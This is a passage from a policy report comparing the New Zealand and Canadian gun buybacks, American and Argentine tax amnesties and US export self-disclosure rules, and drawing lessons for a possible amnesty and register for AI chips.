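The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) explains how police set buyback prices. The consulting firm KPMG gave each make and model a base price that reflected its market value just before March 2019. Police paid 95 percent of that price for a gun in new or near-new condition, 70 percent for a used gun that still worked well, and 25 percent for one that was broken or unsafe.

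Assessors put 58 percent of the guns in the top condition category and 2 percent in the bottom one. If expensive and cheap guns were in similar condition, the average payment was about 84 percent of the base price. Owners received a quarter of the base price more for a gun rated "near-new" than for one rated "used", so police had to recruit and train assessors who knew guns well. A typical collection event needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors.

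In a survey of 438 people at these events, 78 percent thought their payment was fair. The survey included only people who had decided to come, so it can't show whether the prices kept others away.

The first price list covered 314 models and the last, in October, covered 454. Police raised the payments for 273 items after owners had handed them in, in 98 cases because police had added the model to the list or increased its price. Owners who came early could benefit from these later corrections, so they had less reason to wait for a better offer. KPMG checked whether an owner could make more money by taking a gun apart and claiming for the pieces. A chip buyback would need a similar check if it paid separately for processors and the servers that hold them.

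Police had more trouble compensating dealers than private owners. They offered dealers what their stock had cost but paid private owners closer to the retail price, so a dealer could gain by presenting stock as personal property. Police tried to keep dealers from claiming at public events, but the control failed at first, and about 20 percent of dealers handed in guns there as their own. Dealers also had to document their claims, and many small shops had poor records. In February 2020, police were still processing 144 of 517 dealer claims. Chip resellers could cause similar delays, especially those who had bought from several suppliers and kept few invoices.

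Police expected the payments to total about NZ$120 million, less than the NZ$150 million budget. Administration was expected to cost up to NZ$35 million, or about NZ$570 for each gun collected or modified. That was nearly double the original estimate, which officials had made quickly from limited Australian information, before they knew what the computer system would cost.

### A firm deadline and a late rush

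Police held the first collection event on July 13, 2019. The table shows their running total through the final night. The first figure comes from New Zealand Police's *Firearms owners hand in 12,183 firearms at over 100 events held nationwide* (2019), and the late-October figure comes from 1News' *Over 32,000 illegal weapons handed in* (2019). The daily averages are approximate because police rounded some of the totals.

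| Date in 2019 | Guns handed in so far | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| August 16 | 12,183 | 360 (since July 13) |
| September 23 | 24,073 | 310 |
| October 31 | over 32,000 | 210 |
| November 22 | nearly 40,000 | 360 |
| December 12 | over 47,000 | 350 |
| December 20 | 56,250 | 1,150 |

Some owners clearly waited until the end, since the last eight days made up 5 percent of the collection period but brought in about 16 percent of the guns. The rush was still much smaller than in California in 1990, when about seven in ten registrations arrived in the last few weeks. New Zealand's owners received their money soon after handing in a gun, and police had held collection events around the country since July, so many had little reason to delay.

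Police also said repeatedly that the deadline would not move. In New Zealand Police's *Four weeks left to hand-in prohibited firearms* (2019), Deputy Commissioner Mike Clement told owners hoping for a change in the law that they were wrong. In *Just 8 days to hand in prohibited firearms* (2019), New Zealand Police promised there would be no extension and warned that anyone prosecuted could lose their firearms license.

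The threat of losing their license probably mattered more to many owners than the prison term. A hunter with one banned rifle and five legal ones risked losing the use of all six. This raised F, the penalty for hiding the gun in the earlier inequality, without requiring a long prison term. A chip agreement could similarly bar companies from operating their declared servers if they hid others, though this would not deter an owner who hid all their chips.

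The government did make one exception. Owners could apply for permission to keep a banned gun, for example to control pests, or have a gunsmith modify it to make it legal. Police could not finish all this work by December 20, so in November the government protected owners who had started one of these processes before the deadline. Clement said this was "not an extension of the general firearms buy-back process", according to Scoop's *Amendment allows extra time for specific firearm processes*. In February 2020, police still had not decided 1,022 of the 1,750 applications to keep a gun.

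The day after the deadline, Clement urged anyone who still had a banned gun to take it to a police station "under amnesty now", though they would no longer be paid for it (New Zealand Police's *Police praise firearms owners' response to the buy-back* (2019)). The statutory amnesty had expired at midnight, so this safe harbor depended on police discretion and was less certain than the original one.

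Police ran a second amnesty and buyback in 2021, which New Zealand Police's *Firearms Amnesty and Buy-back Performance data* (2021) lists separately from the first. If the second buyback covered guns banned in 2019, owners who had refused the first offer could still have been paid.

### How many banned guns remained

By February 13, 2020, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns. Police estimates of how many banned guns there were originally ranged from 54,910 to 240,000, so the share handed in or modified could be from about 26 percent to more than 100 percent. Either the lowest estimate was too low or the count included several thousand guns that were never banned. Some of the guns handed in were legal.

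The range was so wide because New Zealand had no register of most guns. It had once kept one on paper, but a check in 1973 found errors in 66 percent of the entries. The government later decided the register was not worth its cost, and from 1983 it licensed owners instead of recording most of their guns. In 2019, police began with an estimate of about 760,000 rifles in the country and assumed that between 5 and 20 percent of them fell under the ban. The difference between those two percentages alone amounts to more than 110,000 rifles.

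The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which reviewed the estimates for police, had medium confidence in the total number of guns but low confidence in the share that was banned. Customs categories did not match the legal definitions, and owners could turn a legal gun into a banned one by changing a part. The Auditor-General therefore drew no conclusion about overall compliance.

The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners (COLFO), a gun owners' lobby, put the number of banned guns at 170,000. COLFO (2019) based this on data from importers, distributors and customs, and its spokesperson said on the last day of the buyback that owners would keep 100,000. If the total was 170,000, owners had handed in or modified about 36 percent of the banned guns. COLFO opposed the ban, but its estimate falls well within the police range. The institute, however, thought customs data a poor guide to what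 the ban covered.

Police knew much more about military-style semiautomatics, whose owners had needed a special endorsement on their license. They had records of up to 15,037 of these guns. By February 20, owners had handed in 10,009, and another 4,211 were awaiting a decision or payment. Together these made up 95 percent of the recorded guns, leaving 817 for police to trace. If COLFO's total was right, owners had handed in or modified only about a third of the other banned guns.

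The records helped the auditors and also let police telephone the owners of recorded guns directly. As in the Australian Capital Territory, officials could follow up almost every gun they already knew about, even after the main rush. People who had gone through extra checks to own a military-style gun may have been unusually willing to obey the law, which weakens the comparison. But it still strengthens the case for using chip makers' sales records to contact buyers directly.

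New Zealand opened a new gun registry in 2023. It should improve estimates of the number of legal guns, but it cannot show how many banned guns owners kept, because anyone who registered one would be admitting a crime.

### The exposure of owners' records

On December 2, 2019, an outside provider updated the online declaration system in a way police had not authorized. The change may have let gun dealers see other owners' details. According to police, one user opened the records of 436 people, including 34 that showed bank account details and firearms license numbers. The Auditor-General reported that the user was a dealer and that the incident was not a hack.

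Police shut the system down, contacted the people affected and never restored public access to it. Owners could still telephone or go to a collection event, where staff entered their details. The breach came only 18 days before the deadline, so if the website had been the only way to declare, police would have had to extend the deadline or penalize owners for a fault in the government's system.

The breach had no obvious effect on the number of guns handed in. Owners surrendered about 350 a day between November 22 and December 12, nearly the same as in the previous three weeks, and the pace then more than tripled. The breach may still have harmed trust, and the increase might have begun earlier without it. But dealers stopped accepting guns at the end of November, which would also have slowed collections.

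The survey of people at collection events does not measure the breach's effect on confidence, because the interviews ended in September and did not include people who stayed away. The Auditor-General thought the breach might have damaged confidence but noted that owners kept coming. By December, owners who had not yet handed in their guns had to choose between dealing with police and becoming criminals, so many may have come despite trusting the government less.

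A leak from a chip register could do more damage than one from a gun register. A single server can be worth several hundred thousand dollars, and its registered location would interest thieves and foreign intelligence agencies. Owners might accept that risk if they faced a penalty within days, but after a breach at the start of a year-long window, they could put off declaring their chips for months. The agency could limit the harm by collecting payment details separately and showing each contractor only the records it needs.

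### Canada keeps moving its deadline

In May 2020, Canada banned more than 1,500 gun models and variants, including the AR-15 and the Ruger Mini-14. Further bans in December 2024 and March 2025 brought the total to more than 2,500. Amnesty orders protected existing owners from prosecution as long as they met certain conditions.

The first amnesty was due to end on April 30, 2022. The government extended it to October 30, 2023, then to October 30, 2025, and then to October 30, 2026. On March 19, 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear appeals against the 2020 ban. In June, the government announced a fourth extension while the case continued (Bronskill, 2026, *CP NewsAlert*).

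The amnesty will now end 90 days after the Court rules, and the Government of Yukon (2026) does not expect a ruling before mid-2027. The same end date applies to all three bans, although the appeals concern only the first. By then, owners will have been able to keep guns banned in May 2020 for more than seven years without facing a possession charge.

The government offered payment for a much shorter period. The Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program gave individual owners across the country a window in early 2026 to declare the guns they wanted to sell, and collection followed. *Federal 'assault style' gun buy-back program makes MB debut* (Walker, 2026) describes a mobile unit outside a police station in Steinbach, Manitoba, in June. Owners came by appointment, handed over their guns without leaving their cars and got a receipt. Staff expected 95 submissions on the first day of a two-day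 visit.

### How many guns Canada collected

In late March, shortly before the declaration deadline, the government was citing 51,000 declarations, according to *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson, 2026). Wilson wrote for the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, a lobby group that opposes the program, and complained that the number of guns the government was willing to pay for had changed from 136,000 to 151,000 and then 155,000. If each declaration covered one gun, owners had declared between 33 and 38 percent of that number, depending on which figure is used.

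In October, Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) reported, citing government records, that owners had surrendered fewer than half of the banned guns. If the headline's 41 percent is a share of one of the government's targets, it equals 56,000 to 64,000 guns. That is only slightly more than the number of declarations in late March, so it may be the share declared rather than the share collected. The targets were also limits on what the government would pay for, and the number of banned guns in the country could be higher. The 41 percent is not a reliable measure of completeness until the government publishes the figures behind it.

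The government's payments neither confirm nor rule out Blacklock's figure. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* cites a government disclosure of C$58,361,966 in payments to individuals, with no period given. That total would cover about 58,000 guns at an average of C$1,000 each, which is close to Blacklock's figure, but only about 29,000 at C$2,000. Rebel News is a conservative outlet hostile to the program, though the total comes from the government itself.

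Local counts are also scarce. When Rebel News asked how many guns the program had collected in Waterloo Region, Ontario, the government gave only its target, according to *Ottawa won't say how many guns it collected in Waterloo "buyback"*. New Zealand police published running totals throughout their buyback, so owners could see that thousands of others were complying.

### Immunity after the money has gone

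Canada gave the remaining owners a strong reason to wait when it ended its payment offer but extended immunity. Suppose the government had offered C$1,200 for a rifle that its owner would value at C$3,000 if it became legal again. While the offer was open, an owner who waited gave up C$1,200 for a chance to keep the rifle. If he expected no later offer, waiting was worthwhile only if he thought the ban had more than a 40 percent chance of being lifted.

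Once the offer closed, the owner would receive nothing for surrendering his rifle. Even a 1 percent chance that the ban would be overturned made waiting worth C$30, and he had immunity from charges in the meantime. He might still give up the rifle if he disliked storing it or wanted the matter settled, but he had no financial or legal reason to do so before the amnesty ended.

If the owner was sure the government would pay C$1,200 again should the ban survive, he was better off waiting, even while the first offer was open. He would either get the same money later or keep a rifle he valued more. If the government wins in court, it will have to choose between paying again, which would reward the people who waited, and asking them to surrender their guns for nothing within 90 days.

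The order of events in 2026 was also hard on owners who complied early. Those who declared by the spring deadline had heard they would have to dispose of or deactivate their guns by October 30. In June, after the deadline had passed, they learned they could have kept the guns until at least the second half of 2027. A week after the Supreme Court took the case, Wilson's group had already been urging members to withdraw their declarations.

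### Were the extensions a mistake?

Good arguments supported the latest extension. Disposal and deactivation are difficult to reverse, so an owner who complied in October 2026 might have lost the gun permanently even if the Court struck down the ban a year later. Prosecuting owners who waited for the ruling would also have been harsh. The government tied the new end date to the ruling, so owners did not have to guess when the next postponement would come.

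Litigation is a weaker explanation for the earlier extensions, because the government had moved the deadline three times before the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeals. Those extensions mainly protected owners from the government's own delays. It did not open its payment window to individuals across the country until 2026, so enforcing an earlier deadline would have required many of them to give up their guns without compensation.

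Whatever the reasons for the postponements, they probably encouraged owners to wait for another, which they could reasonably expect. Someone who had ignored every deadline since 2022 still had the gun and had broken no law by keeping it, while owners who had complied had gained nothing by acting sooner except, in some cases, a payment. How many owners thought this way is unknown, because the declaration figures do not separate them from people who hoped to win in court or refused on principle. Research on repeated tax amnesties offers a better test of how postponements affect expectations.

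The two countries differed in too many other ways for their results to show the effect of the amnesty's length alone. New Zealand's Parliament was almost united, and police began buying guns four months after the attack. Canadian owners had almost six years to organize, sue and hope for a change of government before most of them could claim any money.

Opponents of Canada's ban also had support from some provincial and territorial governments. Alberta and Saskatchewan passed firearms laws in 2023 meant to hinder federal collection. Yukon opposed both the bans and the payment program, and joined the Northwest Territories and Nunavut in asking for a northern exemption. In October 2026, Yukon's government introduced a bill to create an official advocate for gun owners. An owner there could reasonably doubt that local authorities would help enforce the ban, which lowered the expected penalty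 for keeping a gun after the amnesty.

Gun-control groups were also dissatisfied. In November 2026, they said that Prime Minister Mark Carney's government had not kept its promises on firearms, according to Global News' *Carney Liberals haven't fulfilled firearm commitments, advocacy groups say*. The visible pressure from both sides made the government's next deadline harder for owners to predict.

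A chip agreement would probably face lawsuits too, and governments might have to suspend some of its penalties while courts heard the cases. They could still keep the deadline for declaring chips. Canada's amnesty protected owners whether or not they had told the government about their guns, so it gave them no reason to come forward. A chip law could instead grant immunity during a lawsuit only to owners who declared their chips within the original 120 days. Owners could keep their chips at a monitored site until the ruling, and a court that struck down the law could order the agency to release the chips and delete the records. The government would then have a count of the declared chips even if courts took years to decide what should happen to them.

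## Tax voluntary disclosure programs

Between 2009 and 2018, the IRS, the US tax agency, gave people with hidden foreign bank accounts several chances to come forward and charged them more each time, whereas Canada kept extending its gun amnesty without increasing the penalty for delay. About 56,000 people joined the IRS programs and paid $11.1 billion, according to the IRS (2018). Tens of thousands of others began reporting their accounts without joining.

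### The American offshore account programs

US citizens and residents owe tax on income from anywhere in the world. Anyone whose foreign accounts total more than $10,000 must also report them to the Treasury each year. Deliberately failing to do so can bring up to ten years in prison and a civil penalty of $100,000 or half the account balance, whichever is greater, for each violation. For decades the risk of being caught was low, because bank secrecy laws in countries such as Switzerland kept customers' names from the IRS.

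That changed after an employee of the Swiss bank UBS told the US government how the bank helped Americans hide money. In 2008 a federal court let the IRS demand the names of UBS's American customers, and the bank eventually turned over information on about 4,450 accounts. The IRS opened its 2009 program while account holders still didn't know whether UBS's list would include them. According to *Offshore Tax Evasion* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the IRS required participants to name their banks and advisers, then used this information to pursue other banks and put pressure on their customers.

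The table shows how the terms changed. The cost column uses an example account from the IRS's *2011 Offshore Voluntary Disclosure Initiative Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2011). The account held $1 million at the start of 2003 and earned $50,000 a year, on which the owner should have paid 35 percent tax. The IRS calculated the 2011 figure, and the others come from applying each program's rules to the same account as it grew.

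| Program | Penalty on highest balance | Years of back tax | Cost to the example owner | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–October 2009 | 20% | 6 | $386,000 | 15,000 |
| February–September 2011 | 25% | 8 | $518,000 | 18,000 |
| January 2012–June 2014 | 27.5% | 8 | $567,000 | about 12,000 |
| July 2014–September 2018 | 27.5% or 50% | 8 | $594,000 or $943,000 | about 11,000 |

The costs assume that the owner joined in mid-2012 or late 2014, and they exclude interest on the late tax. The last two participant figures are differences between running totals that the IRS published in 2014 and 2018. Annual disclosures fell from about 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017.

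Most of the cost came from the penalty on the account balance rather than the unpaid tax. Among the 2009 cases GAO examined, the median balance penalty was about $108,000, while the median tax owed was about $13,000. Cases with balance penalties of at least $1 million made up about 6 percent of the 2009 cases but accounted for roughly half of the penalties. By the end of 2012, the 2009 program had raised $4.1 billion. The 2011 program had raised $1.4 billion.

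These terms were still attractive to anyone who expected to be caught. The IRS calculated that the example owner would pay $518,000 under the 2011 program but could owe as much as $4,543,000 if investigators found the account. Even ignoring the risk of prison, an owner who expected the maximum penalties would save money on average by joining if the chance of detection was above about 11 percent.

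The IRS also warned in 2011 that anyone who missed the September deadline would be liable for all the usual civil penalties. Four months after the deadline, it opened another program. An owner who joined in mid-2012 paid about $49,000 more than they would have in 2011, instead of the millions the IRS had threatened. The rising penalty rate gave people who already intended to disclose a reason to do it promptly, but it did little to hurry those who planned to disclose only if their own bank came under investigation.

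### Losing the right to join

People, companies and trusts could join only if their money came from legal sources and the IRS was not already examining their taxes or investigating them for a crime. People who had helped others evade tax could not join. In return for a full and truthful disclosure, the IRS promised not to recommend prosecution to the Justice Department. This promise was weaker than immunity written into a statute, but the IRS said it would "generally eliminate" the risk of criminal charges.

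Applicants first gave investigators their names and their banks' names, and could wait up to 30 days to learn whether they were eligible. A lawyer could ask hypothetical questions without naming the client, but the client could still lose the right to join if the IRS received information about the client's account in the meantime.

A bank customer became ineligible when the government obtained evidence that he or she had broken the rules, not when a court ordered the bank to hand over customer names. Customers therefore had to apply before the bank's records reached the IRS, without knowing exactly when that would happen.

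From August 2014, the IRS also charged a higher penalty of 50 percent to anyone whose bank or adviser had been publicly identified as under investigation or cooperating with one. If one account triggered the higher rate, that rate applied to all the owner's undeclared foreign assets. The example owner's cost rose by about $349,000, to $943,000, as soon as the investigation became public, even if the IRS did not yet have his name.

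A chip agency could use a similar rule for smuggled chips, with better terms for buyers who declared before investigators obtained a smuggler's customer list. The agency would have to word the rule carefully, because it would also have lawful buyers' names from manufacturers' sales records. If having an owner's name ended eligibility, a university would already be ineligible when the agency sent a letter reminding it to register its servers. The American rule avoided this problem by requiring evidence of a violation, which a record of a lawful purchase does not provide.

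### A cheaper route for honest mistakes

The 2009 program was badly suited to people who had not known the rules. GAO found that some participants were immigrants who had opened their accounts before moving to the United States and said they had never heard of the reporting requirement. Some owed little tax but faced a penalty of 20 percent of their savings. In 2011, the IRS introduced lower penalty rates for some small or inactive accounts and let 2009 participants claim them retroactively.

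In September 2012, the IRS opened a separate "streamlined" procedure for Americans living abroad who had not filed tax returns and owed no more than $1,500 a year. It then removed that limit and admitted people living in the United States (IRS, 2014). Applicants had to certify that their failure to comply was not willful. They paid a penalty of 5 percent of the assets involved, which was waived for those living abroad. About 65,000 people had used the procedure by March 2018, more than had joined the main programs.

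Deliberate evaders had a strong reason to claim ignorance, because the penalty on a balance of $1.4 million was $70,000 under the streamlined procedure and $385,000 under the main program. The IRS discouraged this by barring anyone who had used the streamlined procedure from later joining the main program. It also offered no protection from prosecution under the streamlined procedure, so a person who lied to get the lower penalty could still face criminal charges, with a false certification on file.

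Chip owners who missed a deadline through ignorance could have a similar route. A claim of ignorance would be easier to believe from the owner of one old server than from someone who bought 500 chips through a shell company.

### Quiet disclosure

Some people tried to avoid the programs' penalties by correcting their records without telling the IRS why. In what is called a quiet disclosure, they filed amended returns for past years, paid the tax and interest, and hoped the IRS would not look closely. Others began reporting an old account on their current return, as if they had just opened it, and paid nothing for earlier years unless the IRS audited them. Neither group had any protection from prosecution.

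GAO searched for people who had filed late or amended versions of both their tax returns and their account reports for the years 2003 to 2008. After removing participants in the 2009 program, it found 10,595 potential quiet disclosures, while the IRS had identified only several hundred. Some of GAO's cases may have had innocent explanations, since only an examination can show why somebody amended a return. The most suspicious were 3,386 people who had corrected their filings for several years, including 94 who had done so for all six.

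The IRS adopted a new search method after the audit and identified more than 350 cases. By the end of 2015 it had examined 144 taxpayers and assessed about $6.5 million in additional tax, according to GAO. That is about $45,000 per taxpayer, but the number examined equals only 1.4 percent of the number on GAO's list, which suggests that a quiet correction would probably have gone unnoticed.

GAO worried that quiet disclosure made the official programs less attractive and deprived the IRS of information about banks and advisers. Quiet disclosure would do less harm to a chip register. An owner who reported old chips as new purchases in a routine update would still have told the agency where they were, which is the main purpose of the register. But the agency would not learn the chips' history, including who had smuggled them and who else might have bought from the same seller. It could ask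 for that history separately, and offer better protection to owners who gave it, without making it a condition of registering.

### How much came through the programs

In *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2018) used confidential IRS records to measure how many people responded to the crackdown, including those who never joined a program. They counted US residents who reported a foreign account after at least three years without doing so, and added program participants. The total was about 40,000 a year from 2005 to 2008, then rose to about 90,000 in 2009. If 2009 would otherwise have resembled 2008, enforcement caused about 50,000 people to disclose accounts, worth roughly $100 billion in total.

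Of these roughly 50,000 people, only about 15,000 joined the 2009 program. The other 35,000, or 70 percent, reported their accounts outside it. Most of them did not correct their account reports for earlier years either. The number of first-time filers who made such corrections rose by only about 6,000.

Some of the 35,000 may have been paying their taxes and only learned that they had to file another form. Johannesen and colleagues found several signs that many had been evading tax. First-time reports of accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to 4,500. Among people with US addresses, the number of first-time filers with tax haven accounts tripled, while the number with accounts only in other countries rose by 65 percent. The number of first-time filers changed little among Americans living abroad, who have ordinary reasons to use a foreign bank.

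The researchers also compared new filers' tax returns with those of people who had reported the same number of accounts every year. After disclosure, reported income from interest, dividends and capital gains rose about 112 percent among program participants and 63 percent among the other new filers. Most of the increase in interest and dividends did not appear on the forms that American banks send to the IRS, so it probably came from the foreign accounts. Altogether, the disclosures added an estimated $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year in tax, most of it from people outside the program.

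People appear to have paid for the program's protection, rather than disclosing quietly, when they thought the IRS was close to finding them. About 45 percent of program participants had Swiss accounts, compared with fewer than 10 percent of people who disclosed quietly because of enforcement. The pattern was reversed for the Cayman Islands, which the 2009 crackdown did not target.

This study cannot separate the effect of the amnesty from that of the UBS case, the new treaties and the publicity, because they coincided. It does show that official participation can greatly understate the response. Even so, the $100 billion was only about 10 percent of an independent estimate of Americans' offshore wealth. Other owners may have moved their money to less cooperative countries or put it in the names of shell companies. GAO found that some UBS customers had transferred their accounts to smaller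 Swiss banks before joining the program.

### What happens when people expect another amnesty

Economists disagree about whether governments should offer amnesties repeatedly, partly because they disagree about why people accept them. *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy* (Leonard and Zeckhauser, 1987) presents an amnesty as a way to ease the change to tougher enforcement. Someone who has hidden income for years cannot easily start reporting it, because an accurate return may draw attention to the earlier false ones. A government can offer such people an amnesty and then punish those who refuse it. This works only if people believe the tougher enforcement will last, and a second amnesty gives them reason to doubt it.

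*The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (Malik and Schwab, 1991) explains why people who chose to evade tax might later pay up under an amnesty, even though nothing had changed since they filed. In the model, people do not know in advance how much evasion will bother them. Some discover that they hate living with the risk, and an amnesty lets them undo the decision. But people who expect an amnesty have less to fear from trying evasion, so they declare less income to begin with. The model does not show how large this effect is.

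*The Desirability of a Permanent Tax Amnesty* (Andreoni, 1991) argues for keeping an amnesty open at all times. Evaders can least afford a tax penalty when they have lost a job or face a large medical bill. A permanent amnesty works like insurance because it lets them pay a smaller, certain amount to remove that risk. Evasion may increase because it has become safer, but the public can still benefit if enough evaders later come forward. The argument depends on a continuing threat of audits, since evaders would otherwise have no reason to pay.

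The same reasoning supports keeping a less generous safe harbor open after a chip amnesty ends. A company that hides its servers at first might want to declare them when an engineer who knows about them resigns.

Luitel and Sobel, in *The Revenue Impact of Repeated Tax Amnesties* (2007), found that US states' later amnesties raised less money in the short run than their first, and that repeated amnesties were associated with long-run revenue losses. The short-run decline could mean that the most willing people had already paid. The long-run losses fit Malik and Schwab's prediction better. But states often hold amnesties when their budgets are in trouble, so weak revenue may be partly a cause of the amnesties and not only a result. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how complete disclosure was, because one large taxpayer can pay more than a thousand small ones.

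Langenmayr studied the 2009 US program in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (2017). In her model, lower penalties for people who confess encourage tax evasion but can still increase net revenue, because confessions save the government the cost of investigating. According to Johannesen and colleagues, she found that American-owned deposits in offshore financial centers rose in 2009 compared with deposits owned from a group of countries weighted to resemble the United States before the program. She interpreted this as increased evasion.

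The rise in deposits has other possible explanations. The 2009 program began during a financial crisis, when many investors were moving money into cash. Deposit statistics also do not show whether an owner was paying tax. If some Americans closed their shell companies and put the accounts in their own names, American-owned deposits would rise even as compliance improved. Her result is compatible with the finding of Johannesen and colleagues, since a program can bring in old evaders while making evasion more attractive to new ones.

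For AI chips, the main dangers are that people will later buy smuggled hardware and that owners will wait for another amnesty. A cutoff date like the one Shea proposed for machine guns would discourage the purchases but not the waiting.

### Argentina's 2016 amnesty

Argentina had held several disappointing tax amnesties before 2016. The two most recent, in 2009 and 2013–15, had uncovered assets worth only 0.5 to 1.3 percent of GDP. The 2016 amnesty uncovered US$117 billion, or 21 percent of GDP. *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, 2025) examines why it did so much better and what happened to the people who took part.

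The amnesty ran from August 2016 to March 2017 and covered assets that people and companies had held on July 22, 2016. The government forgave back taxes and protected participants from most kinds of prosecution. Participants paid nothing on small holdings, 5 percent on real estate and moderate holdings, and 10 percent on other assets above US$50,000, which rose to 15 percent after December 31. They could avoid the charge by investing a third of what they declared in certain government bonds or domestic funds for five years. About 255,000 people and companies took part, and the government collected US$9.5 billion, or about 8 percent of the declared value.

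The program did better than earlier amnesties even though it charged more. The 2013–15 program charged no penalty, and the 2009 program charged at most 8 percent. The clearest change was a higher risk of detection. In 2014 Argentina had joined the Common Reporting Standard, under which governments automatically send each other information about foreigners' bank accounts. By 2016 it had also signed agreements with Uruguay, Switzerland and the United States, which together held 86 percent of the foreign bank deposits that participants declared.

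The government did not yet have most of this information. The exchanges began only in 2018, and prosecutions remained rare afterward. Participants were responding to what they thought the tax authority would soon learn. A chip agency could use the same expectation by announcing when it would receive manufacturers' and customs records and setting its deadline shortly before then.

The risk of detection explains only part of the participation. Participants also declared domestic assets worth more than 3 percent of GDP and foreign real estate worth 2 percent, and the bank agreements covered neither. Wealthy Argentines trusted the new president, Mauricio Macri, more than his predecessor. His government ran a huge advertising campaign, provided an app for calculating the charge, and promised to spend the proceeds on pensions. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo cannot measure how much each of these factors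 contributed, but they think the combination mattered.

Argentina published the size and date of its increase in advance, so owners knew what waiting would cost them. This clearly affected timing, as most disclosures came in December 2016, just before the rate rose from 10 to 15 percent. The American programs also became more expensive from one round to the next, but people deciding whether to join could not know the next increase in advance. For the programs that opened in 2012 and 2014, which had no deadline, the IRS said only that it might raise the penalties at any time.

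In Argentina, unlike in the United States, nearly all the disclosures came through the official program. The lower cost is probably one reason. An Argentine with a large foreign account could settle everything for 10 percent, while an American in 2009 owed 20 percent plus six years of back tax with penalties and interest.

Before the amnesty, Argentines' offshore assets were worth an estimated 36.5 percent of GDP. About four-fifths of the declared assets were abroad, and these were worth roughly 17 percent of GDP, which suggests that the program captured a little under half of the offshore total. This share is rough because the estimate and the declarations did not cover exactly the same assets, but it is far above the 10 percent that Johannesen and colleagues calculated for the United States.

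### What happened to the people who declared

Macri's government had also made declaring look cheap in the long run. It cut the annual wealth tax from a top rate of 1.25 percent in 2015 to 0.75 percent in 2016 and 0.25 percent by 2018, and proposed abolishing it in 2019. It also gave a three-year exemption from the tax to people who had already been paying properly, so that they would not feel foolish for having been honest.

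In December 2018 the same government abandoned the plan to abolish the tax. A new administration then raised the top rate on foreign assets to 2.25 percent for 2019, the highest in three decades, and set the top rate on domestic assets at 1.25 percent. For someone paying the top rate, the annual tax on US$1 million held abroad rose from US$2,500 to US$22,500. During the pandemic the government added a one-time charge on the wealthiest residents, at rates of up to 5.25 percent on foreign assets. About 10,000 people paid it. Another 2,500 did not file, and about 1,100 of those sued.

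The government had kept its promise about past violations but used the declarations to collect much more than participants had expected. For many of them, the one-time charge in 2016 was a small part of the cost of declaring. In the earlier inequality for chip owners, D should therefore include what a later government might do with the register.

No survey shows how these changes affected participants' trust in the tax authority, but their behavior gives some indication. Reported wealth fell after 2019, especially among the richest 0.01 percent of adults, and more Argentines declared themselves tax residents of Uruguay. Some of the fall may reflect the tax itself, or people bringing money home to qualify for the lower domestic rate. But most participants stayed on the tax rolls. Five years after the amnesty, total declared wealth, adjusted for inflation, was still more than 50 percent higher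 than before it.

One reason is that declared wealth is hard to hide again. An owner who reported US$5 million one year and nothing the next would have to explain where it went. Chips would be similar, since an agency that had recorded the serial numbers would notice if a registered server vanished. The people most likely to remember Argentina's tax increase are those who never declared. The country held another amnesty in 2024, and anyone considering it could look at what had happened to people who declared in the previous one.

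### Current American practice

Since the offshore programs closed in September 2018, deliberate evaders have had to use the IRS's general Voluntary Disclosure Practice, which covers domestic and foreign income. The IRS still promises not to recommend prosecution of those who disclose in time, cooperate fully and pay what they owe. The practice dates from the 1950s, according to White & Case's *The IRS's "Stay Out of Jail" voluntary disclosure tax program is changing!*. The streamlined procedure remained open for people whose failure to comply was not willful.

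The current version has attracted few applicants. Sapinski and Stern, in *Is Federal Tax Amnesty Coming?*, report that many people blame its paperwork and unpredictable penalties. The program normally applies a 75 percent fraud penalty to one year's unpaid tax. People who hid foreign accounts normally also pay a penalty of 50 percent of the account balance.

On December 22, 2025, the IRS (2025) proposed new terms for its voluntary disclosure practice. Applicants would disclose six years and pay a 20 percent penalty on each year's unpaid tax. They would have three months after conditional approval to file everything. Darling de Cortes (2026), in *IRS Proposes Meaningful Reforms to Criminal Investigation Voluntary Disclosure Practice*, expects the lower rate to encourage more people to come forward.

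Some people would pay more under the new terms. Federal Tax Procedure (2025), a law blog, points out that the fraud penalty covers one year while the proposed penalty could cover six. Suppose someone with no foreign account had evaded $17,500 in tax every year. The penalty would rise from $13,125, which is 75 percent of one year's tax, to $21,000, which is 20 percent of six years' tax. The savings would go mainly to people with large foreign balances or one year of unusually high tax evasion.

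Applicants would also still have to describe their willful evasion on a form, which is one reason people might hesitate, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Voluntary Disclosure Update May Fail to Lure Rich Tax Cheats* (2025). In *The IRS Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Voluntary Disclosure Practice Changes* (2026), the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS office that represents taxpayers' interests, welcomed the proposal but called for further changes.

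The comment period ended on March 22, 2026, and the new terms would take effect six months after the IRS made them final. White & Case wrote after the deadline that there was no timetable for a decision. An evader with a large foreign account had good reason to wait, since confessing under the old terms could cost half the balance. The IRS could have reduced that incentive by promising the better terms to anyone who applied while it was deciding, much as it let participants in the 2009 program claim the lower rates it introduced in 2011.

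## How US regulators treat companies that report late or admit violations

A company that broke US export law can reduce its penalty by telling the government before investigators find out, much as tax evaders could in the IRS's offshore programs. This is the closest existing practice to a late chip declaration, because companies own most AI chips and smugglers moved some of them in violation of the same law. The company has to satisfy both the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which sets civil fines, and the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute.

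### What a company must file

Section 764.5 of the export rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, sets out how companies report their own violations. A company that discovers a significant violation should send the bureau a brief notice as soon as possible. It then has 180 days to file a full account with supporting documents, and the bureau can grant extensions. The account should give the names and addresses of everyone involved, and a company official must certify that it is true. The bureau recommends checking the previous five years of exports.

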